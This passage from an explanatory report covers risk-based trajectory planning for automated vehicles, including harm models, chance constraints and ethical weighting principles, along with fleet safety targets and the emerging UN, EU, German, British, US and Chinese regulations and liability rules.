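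p(t) ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y, t) dx dy

The integral covers the area the car would occupy at time t, and f is the density of the cloud. For a long vehicle, the software uses separate clouds for the front, middle and rear. The calculation includes uncertainty about where other people will go, but not errors in detecting or locating them.

The harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes each person's speed. For two road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, travelling at an angle α to each other, the change for A is

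Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2v(A)v(B) cos α)

The square root is the relative speed of the two road users, and the fraction gives the lighter one the larger change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

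An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, and c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. A separate curve for people outside vehicles gives a higher H for the same change in speed.

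The model leaves out age, sex, property damage and helmet use. Leaving out helmets avoids Goodall's problem of a car that steers toward a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. By design, the model also doesn't rank death against lifelong disability, so the curve flattens once a serious injury is almost certain. Hitting a pedestrian even faster then adds little to H, although it makes death more likely.

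The planner scores a path by its highest value of p × H at any moment. Adding the values together would count the same danger many times, because a cyclist who is close to the car now will probably still be close a tenth of a second later. But taking the highest value ignores how long the danger lasts, so driving alongside a cyclist for several seconds may score no worse than passing quickly.

### A limit on the probability of a collision

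A chance constraint is a hard constraint on the probability of an event. For example, a planner might reject any path with a collision probability above 0.001.

Suppose the car can overtake the cyclist either by staying in its lane, which leaves an expected gap of 0.8 metres, or by crossing the centre line, which leaves an expected gap of 1.2 metres. The cyclist's sideways position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

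| Path | Expected gap | Gap in standard deviations | Collision probability | Within the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.8 m | 2.7 | 0.0038 | No |
| Cross the line | 1.2 m | 4 | 0.00003 | Yes |

The planner rejects the narrow pass, however high the penalty for crossing the line. But the second probability depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Cyclists sometimes swerve round potholes, and if one in a thousand moves sideways by more than 1.2 metres, the wide pass is over 30 times as dangerous as calculated.

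A chance constraint also ignores severity. Suppose one path has a 0.0008 chance of hitting a cyclist with a harm of 0.3, and another has a 0.002 chance of scraping a parked van with a harm of 0.001. The constraint permits only the first path, although its risk (p × H) is 0.00024 and the second path's is 0.000002. Limiting p × H instead of p accounts for severity.

Multiplying probability by harm is only one way to combine them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks, which score how badly a path breaks each rule, to paths with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a path has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash that scores 200 and otherwise scores zero. Four common measures of its risk are:

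- the expected score, which is 0.1
- the worst possible score, which is 200
- the value at risk at 99.9%, meaning the score that the path stays at or below in 99.9% of cases, which is 0
- the conditional value at risk, meaning the average score over the worst 0.1% of cases, which is 100.

Requiring the value at risk to be zero is the same as limiting the collision probability to 0.001. In the paper, the ranking of paths depends on both the measure and the threshold, so no path is best under every choice. A developer therefore has to publish its measure and threshold for others to know what it means by "low risk".

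A car that makes hundreds of manoeuvres a day should collide much less often than a limit of 0.001 per manoeuvre suggests, because the planner calculates the probability as though the car will stick to its chosen path for the next few seconds. In practice the car replans many times in that period, and the cyclist may also move away. The real collision rate can't be worked out from the limit alone. A limit on each manoeuvre also doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip, which is the same problem that made thresholds fail in the ethics of absolute bans.

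### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner first sorts candidate paths by validity. A valid path must be physically possible, free of predicted collisions and below a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that maximum, the car stays behind. Among the valid paths, the planner chooses the one with the best total score for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it minimises risk alone.

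The cost of risk combines the other four principles:

- **Total risk.** The planner averages the risks to all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- **Equality.** It averages the differences in risk between every pair of road users.
- **The worst-off.** It takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever the probability, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1. This is the maximin principle, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
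- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger.

The planner multiplies the first three costs by weights and adds them up, then subtracts a term for responsibility. Geisslinger's dissertation explains why the planner needs more than one principle. Minimising total risk alone could put all of the danger on one person. A planner that only equalised risk would choose to put two people at equally high risk over putting them at low but slightly different risks.

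The dissertation describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The figures below are invented, and the risks are in thousandths.

| Position | Risk to car's passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| In the middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Near the truck | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.3 |

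Total risk favours driving near the cyclist, equality favours the middle, and the worst-off principle favours driving near the truck. With equal weights, the choice of path, and therefore the danger to the cyclist, depends on the exponent γ. If γ is 1, the greatest harm is at least 300 thousandths on every path, which outweighs the other two costs, so the car drives near the truck. If γ is 10, the three harms shrink to about 6, 1 and 0 thousandths, the totals are 13, 5 and 8.5, and the car stays in the middle.

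Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They think society should agree on them, and suggest that different countries might choose different values. The maximum needs to be chosen with particular care for crowded places, where every path may exceed it. If that happens, the vehicle picks the safest path without considering progress, and may stop and wait like the robots that froze in crowds.

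### Results in simulation

They compared their ethical planner, which used equal weights, with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from around the world, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users.

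Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk with the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because collisions injure them more severely.

The simulated crashes supported this less clearly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered less harm with the ethical planner, but total harm to everyone outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, and there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. The university said in TUM (2023) that tests had so far been only in simulation and that it planned road tests with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

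### Work since 2023

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. They conflict, for example, in the choice of a position between the truck and the cyclist. Weighting the principles produces a decision but does not explain why a certain amount of equality is worth a certain amount of extra risk.

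Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the total-risk, equality and worst-off principles to train a neural network. They rewarded the network for making progress and driving smoothly, and limited its average accumulated risk. They trained it on 1,300 recorded American traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. At the strictest limit, the average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a version that considered only its own risk and 0.398 for one trained without accounting for risk. The ethical version's own risk was also the lowest of the three.

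These results are weaker than they look. The scores varied so much between scenarios that the gap between 0.071 and 0.099 may mean little, and at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to itself. The test also used the same measure of risk as the training. That measure gives a collision probability of zero unless the expected positions of the two road users overlap, so a car could pass very close to a cyclist and still get a perfect score. A limit on the average cost also does not stop the car from occasionally taking a very dangerous path.

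In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ask whose estimate of risk the planner should use. They give the example of an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. Its software calculates a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver has not seen the car coming and may react badly. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner misses such differences in both uncertainty and severity. The criticism is fair for uncertainty, but the planner's injury model does give a cyclist and a car different harms from the same crash.

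Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's own risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. Compared with the planner that minimised only the car's risk, the averaging planner increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. The averaging planner drove more assertively when other drivers could easily predict the car's movements. In one merge it took a narrow gap, but when the researchers made the other drivers less certain about the car's path, it slowed down and used a larger one. The researchers had to set that uncertainty by hand because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage.

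Risk planning can also help when a crash is hard to avoid. RSS requires evasive action only if it would prevent the collision. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions and reduced the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. In a single crash, that reduction would remove about three quarters of the energy.

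### Who bears the risk

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) helped move the debate from choices between lives to who faces how much risk. A bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. A car's position in its lane can also shift risk between road users, and it does so on ordinary trips as well as in emergencies.

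Moving a car a few centimetres within its lane can shift the risk of injury from one group of people to another. Suppose a company's fleet drives between a truck and a cyclist a billion times, and these encounters seriously injure 100 cyclists and 60 passengers. The company then moves its cars 10 centimetres closer to the cyclists, and the same number of encounters seriously injures 120 cyclists and 45 passengers. Across the fleet, 15 fewer passengers and 20 more cyclists are injured, but the change is far too small to notice on any one trip, and no recording would show that the car was positioned to favour its passenger over a cyclist.

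Companies have a reason to make this exchange because passengers are their customers. Geisslinger expects that if they do, collisions between automated cars and trucks will fall faster than other kinds. By contrast, an expert group advising the European Commission recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, and that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities in risk (reported in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*).

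One argument for protecting cyclists more than passengers is that cars cause most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. Their planner therefore gives everyone in a motor vehicle a small share of responsibility, based on the vehicle's mass. If the planner counts only 60% of the passenger's risk in the truck example, the average risk falls from 3 to 2.8 near the cyclist and from 3.5 to 2.3 near the truck, so minimising total risk now keeps the car away from the cyclist.

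The planner also gives less weight to the safety of people who break traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and would discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars knowing the cars will stop. But the software can't detect that someone has run into the road to escape an attacker, and a child may not understand the rule. Giving less weight to someone's safety is also a harsh penalty for jaywalking, and it is hard to see how it could deter anyone who doesn't know how the planner works.

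The mass rule avoids these problems because it does not depend on anyone's reasons for acting. Its weakness is that bus passengers sit in one of the heaviest vehicles on the road without having chosen to endanger anybody.

Whatever the reason for discounting a person's risk, the planner must never favor a path because it endangers them more. To prevent this, Geisslinger and colleagues keep each person's responsibility below 1, but that is not enough because their formula, as written, averages the risks and not the discounts. With four road users, each risk has a weight of one quarter. Subtracting 40% of one person's risk would make its weight negative in that part of the cost, so a path that endangered them more would score better. Averaging the discounts as well keeps the weight positive.

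### Targets for a whole fleet

Regulators usually express acceptable risk for a whole vehicle or fleet, not for each path. Koopman and Widen describe two standards that set no numerical limit. The prevailing standard in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk, while Britain requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed that licensing automated systems is justified only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers call this a positive risk balance.

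For RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target of one death per billion hours of driving, because they assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people. They took the figure partly from aviation, where they say it is the probability that a wing will fall off in flight.

### Why the proof would take 30 billion miles

Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of driving m hours without one is

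(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

At the target rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, a car has a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of driving a billion hours without one, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. A car twice as dangerous would still have a 14% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, so showing that a car meets the target would take more than 30 billion miles. For a car that just misses the target to have only a 5% chance of passing, the test must be long enough that the car would be expected to have about three fatal accidents (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). That requires about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

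A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than 11 years to cover the first billion hours. Its planning software would change many times in that time, and each change would restart the count.

The estimate of human safety also affects the result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume one fatal accident per 30 million miles, but Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million. A vehicle a thousand times safer than that would have one death per 74 billion miles. A 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, cited in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), found that comparing automated vehicles with human drivers could take from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

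Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that simulation can replace road testing, although it is much faster. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software. A new version may, once in a hundred million hours, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model how people react to that behaviour, its results won't include the crash.

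*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes relying on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proof for the planner's decisions and testing only the sensors statistically, using around 100,000 hours of recordings. This requires far less driving than testing the whole vehicle statistically, but it replaces evidence from the road with the assumptions behind RSS.

### Comparing automated and human drivers

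Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes fewer miles than showing that it is a thousand times safer, but it requires a fair comparison. Koopman and Widen describe a new automated car that drives on quiet city streets in good weather. The average American driver has a 12-year-old car and also drives in snow, on dangerous rural roads, and sometimes drunk, so comparing the two would be unfair. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest.

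If every automated car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not, the automated fleet may have fewer deaths even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall, who estimated that early users of a driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

A past average can also become outdated suddenly. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but a faulty update could cause thousands of automated cars to make the same mistake on the same day.

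### When a good average hides a wrong

Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers overall, but argue that this is not enough. In one of their examples, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, taken from Goodall, they save 1,000 people in cars and kill 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the extra pedestrians killed do not benefit from the reduction.

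They therefore add several conditions. Automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups, drive negligently or ignore the industry's safety standards. They should also meet regulators' requirements for individual features and address concerns about ethics and fairness.

The ban on transferring risk would change what a planner does in an emergency. Koopman and Widen suggest that once the software predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers, whereas a planner that minimises total risk could choose to swerve.

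Koopman and Widen acknowledge that these conditions have a drawback. If a regulator kept the cars in Goodall's example off the road, 900 more people would die. Some researchers argue for introducing automated cars as soon as they reduce deaths, even by 10%. But there are usually other options besides accepting a fleet as it is or banning it. If the cars keep hitting pedestrians in one kind of situation, the company can often change the software or avoid driving in that situation.

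It is harder to know whether a particular group has become less safe. If a group accounts for 1% of deaths, measuring its risk as precisely as the overall risk takes about 100 times as many miles. Waiting for statistical proof might take decades, so a regulator would often have to act on a pattern in a small number of crashes.

The condition on negligence applies to each act separately. If a car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, its company cannot excuse the death by pointing to lives the fleet saved elsewhere. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want software held to the same standard.

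One proposed goal is for automated vehicles to have fewer at-fault crashes than ordinary human drivers, and fewer crashes in total. Avoiding blame is therefore not enough. A fleet that often brakes for no visible reason could miss the goal for total crashes because other drivers keep hitting it from behind, even if those drivers are always legally at fault.

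## What the law asks of an automated vehicle

Most lawmakers have chosen to judge an automated vehicle partly by its conduct in each crash and partly by its record over many miles. None of the rules of the United Nations, the European Union, Germany, Britain or the United States requires that automated vehicles never hurt anyone. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, calls it "unrealistic" to expect zero collisions.

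### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and EU members. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, Canada and China, but each of them has to write it into its own law before it is binding there.

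Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The central requirement is that an automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Regulation 185 also requires the system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", although the text describes this only as a general concept and sets no maximum crash rate. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the drafters chose a "safety case" over a single measure of performance.

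A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at crossings. The argument could be that the car detects a pedestrian from at least 60 metres away and needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The evidence would be test results for both figures. An approval authority or an assessor then looks for gaps, such as tests that all took place in daylight.

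UN News (2026) lists other duties for the manufacturer. It must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from design onwards. It must also show that its test methods, including any simulator, are credible. This requirement partly answers the concern of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that a simulator may miss how people react to new software. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety data for investigators.

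According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This lets one regulation cover both a taxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway, but it leaves the competent and careful driver largely undefined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines what such a driver would do. The manufacturer could use a mathematical model of a driver, a list of good driving behaviours or both, and the authority would not presume that one approach is better. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same regulation by comparing their cars with different imaginary drivers. The guidance is still a draft, and the forum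 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The drafters also had to decide whom the rules protect, a question Clarke raised about the term "human being" in the First Law. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

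### A careful driver in numbers

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, was much more specific about the human driver. It took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a motorway but may prompt the person inside to take over. According to the copy on Lexploria, a legal database, the first version applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

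Under Regulation 157, an automated car must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the models of a driver that the regulation offers for deciding what is preventable. They cover three motorway events: another vehicle cuts in, moves out to reveal something slower, or brakes. If the model driver would avoid the crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

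The first model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a vehicle is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Timing starts when the middle of the other vehicle is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, because drivers often drift by smaller amounts without meaning to change lanes.

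Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at 40 km/h in the next lane begins to cut in. The gap between them shrinks by 5.6 metres every second until the model driver brakes.

| What the model driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the cut-in | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Waits for the brakes to reach full force | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
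| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |

The model driver therefore needs a gap of 10 metres. If the gap is 11 metres when the other car starts to drift, the crash is preventable and the automated car must avoid it. If the gap is 9 metres, the model driver hits the other car with a speed difference of about 14 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

A machine could do better, and Regulation 157 has a separate formula for cut-ins that assumes faster reactions. The EU uses a formula of the same kind in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The EU formula starts when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the automated car's lane. It allows 0.1 seconds to begin braking and 0.3 seconds to reach 6 m/s². The car must avoid the collision if the time left before impact, at the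 current speeds, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 20 km/h, the limit is 0.71 seconds. In the 9-metre case, if the other car drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.7 seconds to get from the model's starting point to 30 centimetres over the line. The gap is then 5 metres, which leaves 0.9 seconds. The EU formula therefore requires the automated car to avoid a crash that the model driver could not, and so does the formula in Regulation 157.

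The competent and careful driver standard is weaker than it first appears, because it excuses an automated vehicle for any harm an attentive person could not have prevented, even if the vehicle could have. Regulation 157's second model narrows the gap between what the driver and the vehicle could prevent by assuming a driver who slows down early when a conflict seems to be developing.

### The EU's limits on risk

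The 2022 regulation, which the EU has since amended, combines rules for particular situations with a limit on overall risk. The original text requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car hits them at 29 km/h. It has slowed by 21 km/h, so it complies. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car has slowed by only about 7 km/h when it hits them. No car could brake hard enough to meet the requirement in every such case, so whether a car passes depends heavily on which cases an authority tests. The regulation suggests using the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme,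 as a guide.

The EU requires an automated vehicle to avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes at full power, unless another vehicle has just cut in between them. This is stricter than RSS, Mobileye's model of reasonable care, which assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. A manufacturer may depart from the EU regulation's figures if it can show that its vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

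The regulation also covers injuries caused by braking, which would leave a car following the First Law with no permitted option. The formula for a car cutting in assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when the vehicle carries standing passengers, because harder braking could throw them to the floor. This raises the time limit at a speed difference of 20 km/h from 0.71 to 1.32 seconds. For a pedestrian or cyclist, however, the regulation assumes 6 m/s² even with passengers standing, and so allows more danger to the passengers when the person in front of the vehicle is unprotected.

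The definition of "unreasonable risk" sets the limit on overall risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall, for the vehicle's occupants and other road users, than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure. The suggested target is a hundred times less strict than the one Mobileye chose for RSS. A manufacturer would still need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour, to be 95% sure of meeting it. Even Waymo has not driven that far, so a manufacturer applying to sell its first automated vehicle has to rely mainly on tests and arguments.

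### Germany's rule and the ethics commission

Germany legislated a year before the EU. The explanation to the bill that went to the Bundestag in 2021 gives the lack of harmonised international rules as the reason. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm
- takes account of the importance of different interests when harm to one of them is unavoidable, and gives human life the highest priority
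- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

A commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving in 2017. One requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Another forbids distinctions between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also considered that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised.

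The statute leaves out two further prohibitions from the commission. The first is that nobody may offset victims against one another, although programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. This rule has roots in German constitutional law, under which the Federal Constitutional Court in 2006 struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The second is that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. Like Koopman and Widen's ban on transferring risk, this would stop a car heading for a tree from swerving into a pedestrian. Section 1e does not mention numbers of victims or bystanders, so its wording alone does not rule out that swerve.

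The section also affects ordinary driving, because a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. If a parked van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line, a car in Germany must stop and get the supervisor's approval before crossing the line. In Britain, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so the car could go round legally. Gerdes and Thornton wanted the planner to decide such cases itself by weighing the violation against the delay.

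The EU's 2022 regulation repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and adds that a vehicle must not put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside it. This rule does not forbid putting pedestrians first, so it is narrower than Comenius Blog's *Top priority* suggests, which interprets it as giving every life equal value wherever the person is. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how vulnerable each road user is. A planner may therefore treat a cyclist as easier to injure than someone in a car, but it may not value a young cyclist's life above an old one's.

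### Ethical guidance without legal force

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly how a car should behave in an unavoidable crash. It considered a car's behaviour acceptable if it followed from how the car continuously distributes risk, provided that the aim was to improve safety and equality between groups of road users. According to the copy of the *20 Recommendations* on the legal database vLex, the group also asked for an objective baseline and consistent measures so that the public could see whether automated vehicles were really safer. This approach concentrates on the many small choices that precede a dilemma, whereas Germany's section 1e applies once the dilemma arises.

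ISO 39003, a 2023 international standard, gives guidance on the ethics of fully autonomous vehicles. It lists matters that designers should consider, but does not prescribe how the car should make decisions or what it should decide. A company can follow it and still choose almost any of the planner rules described so far.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines driving safely as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and driving legally as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

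The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer than they would be without these vehicles. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles for consultation, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable people.

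The choice of a human standard was controversial. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent driver standard and 39% opposed it. The government points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

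The draft does not use a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because a small trial cannot produce enough data, crash rates vary between roads, and the results arrive only after the vehicle is in use. Instead, it relies on behaviour that examiners can observe. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the methods it uses to test human learners, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. The draft defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

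The Department for Transport assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but unproven. Examiners see a vehicle in common situations, but deaths are rare and may come from a situation that no test included. As a later check, the Act requires the transport secretary to report each year on how the vehicles have performed.

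### The United States and China

The United States has no federal driving test for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads and who is legally responsible for traffic offences. Since July 2026, for example, police in California have been able to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

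China is writing national standards for vehicles that need a person ready to take over and for those that don't. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that they will be mandatory and more detailed than the UN's global regulation. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft sets minimum safety levels for each degree of automation and includes standardised test scenarios, so it may leave manufacturers less freedom than the UN's safety case does.

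### One crash or the whole record

Most of these systems examine both single events and the overall record, but they give them different weight.

| Rules | Conduct in each event | Record overall |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulations of 2026 | Safety case based on a competent and careful driver | Monitoring and reports after approval |
| UN Regulation 157 | Must avoid crashes that a model driver could prevent | No target crash rate |
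| EU regulation of 2022 | Set scenarios, traffic law and a ban on weighing people | Risk no higher than with human drivers |
| Germany's section 1e | Avoid and reduce harm, with human life first | No target crash rate |
| Britain's Act and draft principles | Observed behaviour before authorisation | Annual report, and roads must become safer |
| United States | Traffic law, lawsuits and recalls for defects | No federal target |

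The EU's definition of unreasonable risk combines the risk to everyone, so it would allow the fleet in Goodall's example, which saves 1,000 people in cars but kills 100 more pedestrians. Britain's draft would be harder to satisfy because it calls for vehicles to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group, but it does not define "disproportionate".

A car that often brakes for no visible reason may not break any scenario rule, so rules about single events can miss the problem. A regulator therefore needs the record to find such patterns, and the rules about conduct to deal with single violations, such as running a red light.

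### A duty of care for the computer driver

Approval rules do not settle who pays when an automated car injures someone. In English and American law, an injured person can usually claim from a human driver by showing that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. For automated cars, which have no such driver, William Widen and Philip Koopman propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. The manufacturer would pay if the software breached that duty.

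Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. If the cyclist sues over a defective product, they may have to hire experts to examine the software and show that a safer design was possible. This could cost more than the damages for a broken arm. Under the proposal, the cyclist would only have to show that a reasonable driver would have stopped and that the taxi's failure to stop caused the injury. A video from the junction might be enough, without anyone having to explain what happened inside a neural network.

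Courts judge drivers by what they did rather than how hard they tried. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. The same test can apply to a computer without any theory of its mind, even if only humans can be careless.

The complaint that a human standard is too lenient for a machine is harder to answer. In the cut-in with a 9-metre gap, the computer driver would be excused because a human driver would be, even if the computer could have braked in time. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has suggested that once computers drive more safely than people, courts should compare a driver with a reasonable computer. That would raise the standard as the technology improved, but a court would again need experts to establish what other companies' software could do. Approval rules can partly make up for the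 leniency of a human standard, as the EU formula does.

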